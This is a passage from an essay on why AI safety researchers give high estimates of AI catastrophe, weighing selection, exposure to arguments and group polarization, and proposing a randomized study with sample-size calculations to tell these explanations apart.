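But people don't choose jobs by their risk estimates alone. The advocacy group Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the first twelve interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. A high estimate gave both men a reason to care about the problem but didn't determine where they worked on it.

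Selection can explain why a community consists of people with high estimates, but not how those people came to have them. Some may have read a convincing argument years ago. Others may have watched AI systems improve and drawn their own conclusions, or may tend to expect new technology to go wrong. The 26% of AI researchers who already give high estimates have had plenty of opportunities to hear the case for risk, so exposure may have raised their estimates before any survey.

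### What discussion might add

The first reason to suspect that discussion among colleagues raises estimates is that they differ widely within the AI safety community. In Bensinger's survey, MIRI staff gave a median of 70% and respondents from other named organisations gave 26%. That is a difference of 1.9 in log-odds, nearly as large as the one between 30% and the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Everyone in the survey worked on these questions and had presumably read a lot about them, so the number of arguments they had seen is unlikely to explain the difference. Colleagues who talk every day could have raised one another's estimates.

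Pessimists could also have chosen to work together. MIRI is known for its pessimism, which attracts pessimists, and only five people identified themselves as working there. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar cluster when it asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. The most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university, Chalmers (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*). They may have persuaded each other or read the same books, but we can't tell which from their answers alone.

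The prediction from group polarization is also uncertain. A group whose median estimate of catastrophe is 30% leans toward survival relative to even odds, but toward catastrophe relative to what most other people think. In Chicago Booth's example, colleagues who started below the middle of the scale moved down. An AI safety group would more plausibly move up, because most of its members' arguments are about danger. But if social comparison matters more than the arguments, the result depends on whose approval the members want.

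Some people in the community apparently feel pressure to give lower estimates. One commenter on Bensinger's post recalled feeling odd about answering 65% to questions where he expected many reputable effective altruists to say 10%. He also noticed that he gave lower numbers than usual to people he thought would find high ones off-putting. Bensinger has a related theory that scientists sound sober when they call a risk small but worrying, and like cranks when they call it large. If this pressure is common, talking to colleagues who give moderate estimates could hold a person's own estimates down.

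The available studies do not show that discussing AI risk makes people's views more extreme, but none of them tested a group whose members were all already worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned experts became slightly less concerned while debating skeptics. Good Judgment's superforecasters were initially skeptical but raised their estimates from 0.3% to 1%. That is a rise of 1.2 in log-odds, more than twice the effect of the Observatory's articles and videos, though discussion may have caused little of the rise.

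Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued in the 1970s that group discussion shifts people's views mainly by exposing them to new arguments. In a 1975 experiment, they told people how others had answered a dilemma, and found that people changed their answers only if they also had a chance to think about that dilemma. If they are right, reading a transcript of a discussion should have much the same effect as taking part in it, and reading could explain a good deal of what looks like group polarization. But in the experiments that Sunstein reviews, merely learning other people's opinions produced about half the shift that discussion did, which suggests that those opinions matter more than Burnstein and Vinokur argued.

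The distinction between exposure and discussion is especially blurred in AI safety, where much of the conversation takes place in writing. Someone who reads LessWrong every evening but never posts counts as exposed to the arguments, not as having discussed them. But she reads both arguments and replies, and she sees which ones other readers preferred. That is most of what she would get from a group discussion.

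### A study that could separate the explanations

A researcher who wanted to settle the matter could recruit people who know little about AI risk, ask for their estimates in private, and assign them at random to five conditions:

- no material about AI;
- a one-sided case for AI risk, to read alone;
- the same case with replies from skeptics, to read alone;
- the one-sided case, followed by a group discussion;
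- the two-sided case, followed by a group discussion.

Everyone who reads alone should then spend as long writing down their thoughts as the others spend talking. Otherwise the discussion groups would also have more time to think, which matters if Burnstein and Vinokur are right. Researchers would ask for a second private estimate after the reading and a third after the discussion or writing.

Experimenters should also randomize who talks to whom. Half the discussion groups could have members with similar first estimates, and the other half members with very different ones. If group polarization causes the shifts, like-minded groups that start out worried should become more worried, and those that start out unworried should become less worried. If estimates rise in all the groups, the arguments are a better explanation.

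A commenter on Bensinger's post proposed asking participants for two estimates, one based on the arguments alone and one that also takes account of what other people think. If discussion changes only the second estimate, participants are deferring to the group. Few newcomers will be able to separate the two perfectly, but a large difference would still be informative.

The researchers would then contact everyone again after three months and after a year. They would ask for new estimates and record who had taken a course on AI safety, applied for a job in the field or started attending its events. The competing explanations predict different results.

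| Main explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Reading raises most people's estimates substantially, the rise lasts, and discussion adds little |
| Exposure combined with selection | The average rise is small, but a few readers move a long way, stay there and are the ones who join |
| Selection alone | The people who join had high estimates before they read anything, and similar people who read nothing join just as often |
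| Group polarization | Worried groups rise more than worried people who read alone, and unworried groups fall |

The study would need about 1,200 people per condition to detect a 3-point difference among people who read alone. Discussion conditions would need more, because people who have talked to each other tend to give similar answers, so a group of six provides less information than six separate readers. If answers within such groups had a correlation of 0.1, each discussion condition would need 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 times as many people, or 1,800.

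Even that might be too few to learn much about who joins. If 1% of the participants in a condition of 1,800 entered the field, the average estimate of those 18 people would have a standard error of about 6 points. Researchers could count a smaller step, such as signing up for a free course, or recruit computer science students, who are more likely to take a job in AI safety than the average member of an online panel. Students are less representative of the public, but more similar to the people whose estimates need explaining.
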